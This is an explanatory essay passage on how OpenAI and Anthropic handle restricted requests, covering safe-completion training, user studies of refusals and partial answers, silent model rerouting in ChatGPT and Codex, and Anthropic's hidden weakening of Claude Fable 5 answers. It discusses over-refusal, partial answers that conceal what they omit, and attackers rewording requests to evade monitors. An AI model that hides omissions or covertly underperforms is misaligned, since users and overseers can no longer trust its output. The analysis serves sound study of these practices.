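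This works fairly well for openly harmful requests. But the model mainly learns to judge the user's apparent intent, and learns much less about which details make an answer dangerous. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate the problem with two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 gave a full technical answer to the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but replied to the more bluntly worded one, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A user who gets the refusal can try again with textbook-style wording.

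The fireworks question is dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help a technician prepare a display or help someone build a bomb. Suppose 1,000 people ask it and one means harm. A model that must either answer fully or refuse will turn away 999 people with good reasons for asking or give the attacker a full answer. A general answer without the dangerous specifics gives the 999 some help, though perhaps not all they need, and gives the attacker much less than a full answer would.

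Many biology questions present the same difficulty. A rule against answering anything about viruses would block students and researchers, while a looser rule could allow instructions that help someone cause an outbreak.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's newer method, safe-completion training, scores the content of the reply instead of the decision to refuse. It starts with a supervised stage, in which the model learns from examples:

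1. The developers take a request on a sensitive subject and add OpenAI's written policy for that subject, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produces the reasoning and a reply.
3. Another model checks the reply against the policy, and the developers discard the example if the reply is unsafe.
4. The developers take the policy text out of the request and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and reply without it.

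The new model therefore learns to apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, but that time it instructed the model to choose between complying and refusing. The new instruction allows three kinds of reply. If the request is harmless, the model can answer directly. If the policy restricts the subject without ruling it out, the model can give a "safe completion", general guidance without working details. If it can't safely help even in part, it should decline politely, give a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

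In one training example of a polite refusal, the user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The assistant declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to allow partial answers. The old policy ruled out anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether a reply would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no practical guidance. Intent still matters in clear cases. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it could give to someone else.

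Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. Two reward models, which are programs that score replies, each read the request and the final reply. One gives a safety score from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The other gives a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. The training program multiplies them:

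reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply gets a high helpfulness score if it helps well either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. The scores below are invented to show how the formula treats five possible replies to a dual-use question.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
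| General answer with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General answer, with a note of what it leaves out | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same general answer without the note | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

If the program added the scores instead, the full instructions would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a dangerous answer would do almost as well as a safe one. Because the program multiplies them, a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. A bare refusal also earns very little, although refusal training would have treated it as a complete success whenever the request called for a refusal.

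### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, and changed only the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in many other respects, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the training's effect.

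The researchers took about 9,000 requests on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use and generated four replies to each. About two-thirds of the requests were about illegal activity. Automatic graders classified the requests as harmless, dual-use or malicious, marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use requests. Safety on other requests stayed about the same, except for a small drop on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

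In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The scale largely explains why a higher score can be desirable even on malicious requests. An outright refusal scores 1 and a reply that only offers safety advice scores 2, so adding a sensible warning to a refusal can gain a point. A partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3, with or without a statement that something is missing.

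Human reviewers also judged replies to 2,000 requests about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They used their own sense of what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
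| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe replies that remained were also less harmful. On 620 requests about dangerous biology, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This fits the design, since a model trained to keep its answers general will probably reveal less when it misjudges a request than one trained to answer in full.

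The results are good evidence that a partial answer can be about as safe as a refusal and more useful. OpenAI was testing its own models, though the human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic graders. None of the tests measured whether readers could tell that a partial answer was partial.

### Whether the answer mentions the gap

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, presents GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question as an example of the new approach. The reply first declines to give detailed instructions, names the kinds of detail it is leaving out, and explains that they could enable harm. It then refers the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals, and offers to draft a list of questions for a supplier. A technician who reads it knows which parts of the question are still unanswered and where to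 take them.

A safe-completion model can easily give such a notice in a sentence because, unlike with ChatGPT's blocked names, the model itself decides what to omit. In the fireworks example, its reasoning before the reply includes the decision to leave out specific numbers.

But the published method doesn't require the model to tell the user what is missing. Its description of a safe completion covers only what the reply may contain. Disclosing the omission can raise the score for indirect helpfulness, which includes transparent refusals. However, if a general answer already scores well for addressing the task, disclosure may not increase the reward, as in the two rows with equal rewards in the table above. If the helpfulness model gives higher scores to smooth, confident answers, training could even discourage disclosure.

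The fireworks reply shows that GPT-5 can give such a notice, but OpenAI chose that reply to illustrate the method. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the model's other partial answers include a notice.

### How people rate refusals and partial answers

Researchers had begun to compare styles of refusal before GPT-5. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, one on requests that a model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that its policies restricted. They compared a brief denial with denials that gave facts, expressed an opinion or diverted the user to something else. Participants generally liked being diverted, but they found the brief denial the most frustrating and rated it the least useful, appropriate and relevant.

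*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added partial answers to this comparison. The researchers had 480 people in the United States each rate eight replies. They wrote questions that look innocent, such as a request for classic jokes, and gave each participant a motive for asking, such as compiling a coffee-table book as a humorist or finding jokes to turn into insults. Half of the replies were full answers, and the rest were bare refusals, refusals with an explanation, refusals with an alternative, or partial answers.

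The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were deliberately vague and did not state that the chatbot was refusing anything. They describe this as creating "an illusion of compliance". Unlike GPT-5's reply about fireworks, these answers hid what was left out.

Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. Each average below is the average for a full answer plus the effect that Zheng and colleagues report.

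| Reply | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Frustration | Would use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer, no notice | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Satisfaction was 1.41 points lower with partial answers than with full answers, and 3.45 points lower with bare refusals. Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance is the best strategy for a chatbot that can't be sure of a user's intent.

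The transparency ratings are a reason for caution. A refusal with an explanation tells the user that a restriction applies and why, while the vague answer conceals the restriction. Yet participants rated the vague answer slightly higher for how transparent the chatbot *seemed* about what it chose to disclose, at 4.41 against 4.25. The difference is small and may be chance, but concealing the restriction did not lower the rating.

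Participants noticed that the partial answers fell short, rating them 1.34 points lower than full answers on how far the chatbot had complied. They rated bare refusals 4.18 points lower than full answers. But the survey had no question about whether participants thought the chatbot was holding something back or had nothing more to say. Someone who believes it had nothing more to say has no reason to look for the restriction or ask why it applies.

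The overall averages hide the effect of motive. Partial answers scored 0.76 points below full answers for satisfaction when participants had a harmless motive, and 2.05 points below when they had a harmful one. A partial answer seems to have served the humorist fairly well and the person collecting insults rather badly, which is roughly what a developer would hope for. But participants were only playing these roles, and most of the questions were so mild (one was about the benefits of a balanced diet) that leaving out details would do an honest user little harm.

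Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they rarely gave partial answers by default. Five reward models and GPT-4o acting as a judge often ranked partial answers below the other ways of declining. Safe-completion training can be seen as correcting this, because its helpfulness score is higher for a partial answer than for a bare refusal.

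### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

People may judge replies to their own questions differently from replies to invented situations. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a request, see replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, with 88% accuracy. This gave him 49,938 comparisons, each based on a single request.

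Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Ethical refusals, such as those citing safety or the law, won 8%, and technical refusals, such as those citing a lack of access to live data, won 16%. When compared directly with an ordinary reply, an ethical refusal won 4% of the time. Pasch also reports that users were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the question.

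The tone of ethical refusals may be part of the problem. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user's intent, while a technical one is only a statement of the model's limits. Someone who asked an innocent question then gets no answer and may also feel accused.

Pasch's data also include replies that raised an ethical concern and then answered the request anyway, at least in part. One reply said it did not encourage gambling, then gave the betting formula the user wanted. These replies won 38% of their comparisons, about the same as ordinary replies. Of the replies in these studies, they come closest to a partial answer with an open notice, and their win rate suggests that users don't mind a notice much if they also get something useful.

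The comparison makes the notices look somewhat better than they should, because Arena users tend to prefer longer replies. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch adjusted for length and for how closely a reply matched the request. After these adjustments, an ethical notice lowered the chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, while an ethical refusal lowered it by 32. Many of the replies with a notice answered the whole question, so the figures don't show how users would react to a partial answer with a notice disclosing the gap.

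The same paper compares users with AI judges. To test and train models, developers often have one language model rate another's replies, because this is much cheaper than paying people. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, judge the Arena comparisons. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged, 27% when Llama did, and 8% when users did.

Those win rates exaggerate the gap, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. The number of wins for each loss is a fairer comparison:

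| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Answer with an ethical notice | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The AI judges still viewed ethical refusals much more favourably than users did, but the two were closer on technical refusals. Pasch calls this a moderation bias, and suggests that the judges favour ethical refusals because their own training rewarded them. He doesn't argue that either side is right. Users may undervalue a refusal that protects someone else, because they are the ones who go without the help they asked for.

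The choice of judge can therefore change what a model does in place of a restricted answer. A developer may end up with more refusals than users want by relying on AI judges, or with too few by relying on users' choices. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) points out that refusals can affect which model people choose, which gives companies a commercial reason to err toward too few refusals.

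### False answers, explanations and repeated refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared refusals with both true and false answers. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with replies, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of those who saw refusals also got, with each refusal, a short explanation that the system had found either too little information or conflicting information.

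Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They liked true answers best, then false answers, then refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they had some sense that something was wrong with them, rating them 0.82 points lower than true answers for accuracy.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. When two of 18 replies were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to lose patience with a system that keeps giving reasons for not answering. These explanations concerned a lack of good information. An explanation that cites a safety policy might do worse, given how Arena users reacted to ethical refusals.

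The refusals did little damage to participants' opinion of the system as a whole. When participants rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness at the end, the groups didn't differ measurably. A developer who looks only at ratings of single replies could therefore overestimate how much refusals harm users' overall opinion of the system.

Participants who particularly disliked uncertainty, as measured by a short questionnaire, reacted more strongly than others, rating the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the mistakes of a chatbot that always answers would mislead them most.

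In the studies by Zheng and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated prepared replies to questions they had no real need to ask, and they couldn't follow up. Arena users typed their own requests, but Pasch analysed only conversations with a single request. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) instead treats refusals in conversations about mental health as experiences that unfold over time. If someone has been describing a crisis for an hour before the model refuses, a rating of the refusal alone would miss much of its effect.

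### Satisfaction and justified trust

Satisfaction is how pleased a user is with a reply. Trust is justified when the user relies on a reply only as far as its quality warrants. Users can be satisfied with a reply that doesn't warrant their trust, as happened with the participants who preferred false answers to refusals. Partial answers raise a subtler version of this problem, because a user may be wrong to treat one as complete even if everything in it is true.

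Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for experiments with household chemicals and the dangers of each. The chatbot lists some experiments but leaves out one danger because describing it would amount to instructions for making a toxic gas. If the reply doesn't mention the gap, the teacher may be perfectly satisfied and assume that the list of dangers is complete. If it adds, "I've left out some reactions for safety reasons, so check the product labels," the teacher knows to check but may be a little less pleased, and a satisfaction survey would favour the first reply.

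Nahar and colleagues come closest to testing whether refusals improve trust. They asked whether people trust a system's answers more if it sometimes refuses, because they assume its remaining answers are more reliable. Participants did not trust the answers more, and they were right, because refusing did not make this system more reliable. The group without refusals saw nine true and nine false answers, and the others saw eight of each or seven of each, so half of the answers were false in every group. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would learn to trust a system whose refusals replaced its worst answers.

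In Zheng and colleagues' study, the partial answers gave some information without saying that anything was missing, while the explained refusals mentioned a restriction and gave no information. If people prefer the partial answers, they may value the information, dislike being told about a restriction, or both. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show people the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying what is missing. They could then ask participants whether the answer was complete, whether the chatbot had held anything back, and what they would do next. If the added sentence slightly lowered satisfaction but led many more people to check elsewhere, that would be a strong argument for including it.

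Until someone runs that experiment, developers should be wary of training on satisfaction alone. Nahar and colleagues warn that if people prefer a confident guess to an admission of uncertainty, a model trained on their ratings may learn to guess. Similarly, raters might mark down a reply that admits to leaving something out, but not one whose omission they don't notice. Training would then gradually remove the admissions, even if nobody at the company had decided to hide anything. Whether the user has also been deceived depends partly on what the developer intended.

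A developer can guard against this by scoring the notice separately, so that a partial answer earns its full reward only if it identifies the part of the question it did not answer. Identifying that part need not help an attacker. For example, GPT-5's reply about fireworks names only details that the user had already asked for, so it reveals nothing new about how to ignite anything.

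## ChatGPT and Codex: switching to another model

With a fallback, the company passes the request to a different model instead of having the original model write a partial answer. OpenAI did this with emotional messages in ChatGPT in September 2025 and with cybersecurity requests in Codex, its coding agent, in February 2026. It had disclosed both practices in general terms, but users had to work out for themselves when it had switched models.

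### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already had a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. Since GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the router had sent simple messages to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI let them return to the older GPT-4o. According to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, some users had spoken of losing a boyfriend or girlfriend. So at least some people who chose GPT-4o from the menu cared a great deal about which model they were talking to.

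OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said it would do this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The company was also facing lawsuits in the United States over claims that ChatGPT had helped a teenager to commit suicide.

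When testing began later that month, the router seemed to switch models for much more than acute distress. The Decoder reported that, in users' tests, harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. Requests for something possibly illegal appeared to go to a second model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the tests in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The router selects a model for each message, and each switch is temporary. If a user who has selected GPT-4o writes about her father's death and then asks for a soup recipe, the router might send the first message to GPT-5 and the second to GPT-4o. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

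Disclosing a switch only on request helps only people who already suspect one. It can also mislead when a router chooses a model for each message, because "Which model are you?" is a new message. The answer could come from GPT-4o and correctly name GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 had just written the reply about the user's father. If the users' tests were right that questions about ChatGPT's persona trigger a switch, asking might even cause one.

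Models can also get their own names wrong. In the OpenAI forum post *When i ask GPT-5 what's your model it says GPT-4o, why?*, a programmer shows a GPT-5 model identifying itself as GPT-4 Turbo through the API. ChatGPT may be more reliable, since OpenAI can put the right name in the instructions it adds to each chat.

Paying subscribers complained that they couldn't turn off the switching or easily tell when it happened. One subscriber, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the model menu "basically UI theater".

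Some users did get a notice with the reply. An undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a reply labelled as coming from GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Such a label is more useful than a notice on request because it marks the affected reply without the user having to ask. But it gave no reason, and the user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had switched the model or mislabelled the reply.

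The replacement may well have been better for someone in distress than the model they had chosen. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router began sending conversations with people in distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI said this version handled them as well as its reasoning model and answered faster. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

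These results support switching models, but not without notifying the user. In the statement, Turley gave no reason for omitting a notice. One possible reason is that a banner about a safety model could hurt someone who has just confided in the chatbot. A plain label naming the model, with an explanation for anyone who clicks on it, would avoid most of that harm.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, Codex users were complaining about a different switch.

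### Flagged requests in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but couldn't rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

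OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and to give safe completions, the partial answers introduced with GPT-5, to risky requests that might have a legitimate purpose. A separate monitor checked users' prompts, the model's replies and its use of tools. This monitor combined a broad detector, tuned to miss as little as possible, with a model that reasoned about what the activity was. OpenAI also continually assessed each account's risk and sent "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model".

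The system card disclosed the switching on the day of release. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* also warned that the monitors might affect legitimate security work while the company calibrated them. But a programmer could not learn from either document whether a particular reply had come from another model.

In a post on the forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user describes working with Codex from the morning of 12 February until it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the record of a completed response listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

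Slowness alone would have been weak evidence of a switch. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, someone else had found the new model painfully slow and guessed that heavy demand at launch was the cause. Another user suspected that OpenAI was testing different models on its customers.

Part of the cause was apparently a fault that wrongly flagged some users, which OpenAI then fixed. In a statement quoted in the forum thread, OpenAI promised to notify users of rerouting in every version of Codex. It also said that affected users could verify their identity on a special page to "regain" access to GPT-5.3-Codex. That wording suggests that a flag could affect a whole account, whereas ChatGPT switches models message by message.

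A user in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* objected to providing government identification and a selfie video for the identity check on top of paying $2,400 a year. Someone in the Hacker News discussion reported being switched to another model again even after completing the check.

If an API customer's traffic looked suspicious enough, OpenAI said it might temporarily withdraw access to the model, and it planned for requests to then return an explicit error with the code "cyber_policy". According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the promised notices for Codex had arrived by April. Users saw a message in the product about the rerouting, and the logs still named the model that had answered.

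It isn't clear how much the switch hindered attackers. OpenAI tested both GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 on eleven simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in ten and GPT-5.2 in seven. Irregular, an outside security company, got a different result:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
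| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models in different software, so the figures don't prove that GPT-5.2 was better at these tasks. But they weaken the case for the switch, because an attacker may have lost little from it, while a programmer flagged by mistake lost the model they had chosen.

### What OpenAI's documentation says now

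In 2026, OpenAI again changed how it handles flagged requests. A help page written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT in July describes a pause for additional safety checks. During the pause, Codex offered to retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. If the user did nothing, the original model's reply either continued after the check or was replaced by the message "This content can't be shown".

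The user therefore learned about the restriction before getting a reply and could choose whether to change models. OpenAI added that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". This promise covers only the retry button and doesn't rule out rerouting elsewhere in the system.

The message could also mislead users about the cause. It said that "this request" needed additional checks, but the system could temporarily check everything from an account after a series of requests that looked risky. Someone asking for help with a spreadsheet might then see the message because of earlier questions about network security.

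A later and shorter version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API. It describes a delay, after which the product continues the answer or may not return it. It no longer mentions retrying with another model. It also says that a notice doesn't by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation of its rules.

OpenAI still switches some requests to another model. Its trusted-access programme is now called Daybreak, and individual applicants need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. OpenAI explains in its troubleshooting guide that approval reduces some blocks but does not remove every safeguard. Approved users may still see a refusal, an error or a message that the system has sent their request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of abuse.

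The API has the most detailed rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies them to models the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, customers can temporarily lose access and get the "cyber_policy" error. Customers who want access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support.

A company can send a "safety_identifier", a different code for each of its users, with each request. If it does, OpenAI may restrict only the user responsible for the suspicious activity, after warnings and human review. Without these codes, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation.

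Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain can also get the error for a single request. It may arrive partway through a reply, so their software must handle an incomplete answer.

OpenAI's documentation is less clear about whether ChatGPT still switches models when someone is distressed. The *ChatGPT release notes* record that ChatGPT moved to the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026, but the entries for that month don't mention safety routing.

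### What each kind of notice makes possible

The two episodes and the later changes give examples of five arrangements:

| Notice | Example | What the user can do | What a developer's software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the product | Codex, mid-February 2026 | Suspect a change and search the logs | Compare the model named in the log with the one requested |
| On request | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Ask, if they already suspect a switch | Very little, since the answer is ordinary text and may be wrong |
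| With or after the reply | The GPT-5 label in ChatGPT | Check that reply or take the question elsewhere | Nothing, unless the response data also name the model |
| Before the reply | Codex's offer to retry, mid-2026 | Wait, or accept a weaker model | Nothing, if the offer appears only on the screen |
| Machine-readable error | "cyber_policy" in the API | Nothing, unless the app passes on the message | Stop, record the error, explain it or try a model the developer has chosen |

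An on-screen notice works well for someone reading each reply as it arrives, but less well for a coding agent, which may run for hours without anyone watching. If the system switches models overnight, the programmer needs a record of which changes the weaker model made. Otherwise they may check the code too lightly, or blame GPT-5.3-Codex for mistakes that GPT-5.2 made.

For most tasks, a fallback to another model seems a better default than an error, as long as a notice names the model, as in Anthropic's apps for Claude Fable 5, and the user can choose to stop instead. The fallback risks a worse result, but an error stops the work. Still, an error can't be mistaken for an answer, and someone testing a hospital's software might reasonably prefer one to hours of work by a model they hadn't chosen.

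As with the reason codes for blocked pictures, users learn about the error only if the developer passes it on. OpenAI could require developers to explain it plainly, though it would have few practical ways to check every app.

One security argument for not telling users about the switch is that an attacker who learns that a request triggered the monitor can reword it and try again. But the Codex logs showed the substitute model's name from the start. A skilled attacker would probably think to look there, while an ordinary programmer might not, so leaving out the notice mostly hid the switch from ordinary programmers, whom the monitor was least meant to stop.

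## Claude Fable 5: from hidden weakening to a visible change of model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it openly switched models for some restricted subjects and secretly weakened the answers on another. Codex users had been able to find the name of the substitute model in their logs. Fable 5 users could not have detected a weakened answer that way, because Fable 5 was still the model answering.

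### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic offers with fewer restrictions, as Mythos 5, to vetted partners. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, would answer some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. It said this would happen in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever it switched models.

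The system card described a different arrangement for requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were without telling the user. Anthropic's examples were the software for the first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of specialised chips. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

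Some reports named distillation as the hidden category, but the original passage lists it among the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, which the passage ruled out. The hidden safeguard instead made the stronger model perform below its ability, whereas a quiet switch would at least have given the user Opus 4.8's normal answer.

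### Three ways to weaken an answer

The passage named three techniques as examples, without saying how much worse they would make an answer.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, much as DALL-E 3's rewriting did. For example, the system could add an instruction, hidden from the user, to keep the answer general.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal activity while it works:

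new h(x) = h(x) + a × v

Here h(x) is one layer's list of numbers for the text x, v is the steering vector, and a sets its strength. A common way to find v is to average h(x) over each of two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other. Suppose h(x) has two numbers and averages (4, 1) for expert answers and (1, 3) for shallow ones. The vector from expert to shallow is then (−3, 2). With a = 0.5, steering changes an h(x) of (5, 2) to (3.5, 3), and the later layers work from the altered numbers.

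Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is further training that adjusts only a small number of weights. In one popular version, the developer leaves a large table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 64,000, or 0.4% as many. A company can store this add-on separately and apply it only to flagged requests.

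All of these techniques leave the original model intact, so they suppress an ability for one request rather than removing it. The same user could get a full answer to the next question.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic restricted the subject because Fable 5 might speed up AI development as a whole, and in particular might help other companies build systems as risky as Anthropic's own but with weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the developers most willing to break them. Banning accounts also achieves little against foreign adversaries, whom Anthropic later described as the main target, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

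Anthropic gave a separate reason for the secrecy in a post to developers, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and cause very few false alarms.

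As with Codex, an attacker who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To counter this, the developer has to also flag requests that merely resemble restricted ones.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and the requests Anthropic wants to restrict normally score above 0.8. If careful rewording can lower a score by 0.3, Anthropic has to lower the cut-off to 0.5 to keep catching them, which also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If 0.03% of traffic scores above 0.8 and 0.3% scores above 0.5, the visible safeguard flags ten times as many requests as the hidden one, and most of the extra requests are harmless.

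The trade-off is real, but secrecy probably offered less protection than this suggests. Anthropic had announced the safeguard in a public document, so the developers it was aimed at knew to look for it. A well-funded laboratory could look for weakened replies by asking Fable 5 questions the laboratory had already answered, which would be much harder for a lone researcher. In the same release, Anthropic made the cybersecurity and biology safeguards visible, though it considered those subjects dangerous enough to restrict heavily. It evidently thought a visible safeguard could work, but had not yet built a precise one for AI development.

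### The backlash

Critics objected to the secrecy, and many also objected to the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible safeguards, but asked why it had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the secret degradation "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch.

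Mowshowitz defends much of Anthropic's policy, but he thinks the secrecy did more damage than a tenfold increase in visible switches would have done. He argues that the safeguard might affect only 0.03% of requests, but if people worry about 3% of their requests, they suspect a hundred times as many as it affects.

Users could not have settled these doubts themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team sends 10,000 requests about machine learning, and the safeguard weakens 100 of the answers. If 60% of the weakened answers are poor, and 10% of the other 9,900 are poor for ordinary reasons, the team gets 60 poor answers from the first group and 990 from the second. Anthropic caused only about 6% of the 1,050 poor answers, but the team cannot tell which ones, so it might blame the safeguard for nearly all of them or for none.

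Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see. That is partly fair, since OpenAI's published training method for GPT-5 doesn't require a partial answer to mention what it leaves out. But a tendency that comes from training is part of the model that everyone tests and uses. Anthropic's safeguard, by contrast, picked out particular requests and made the model worse only on those.

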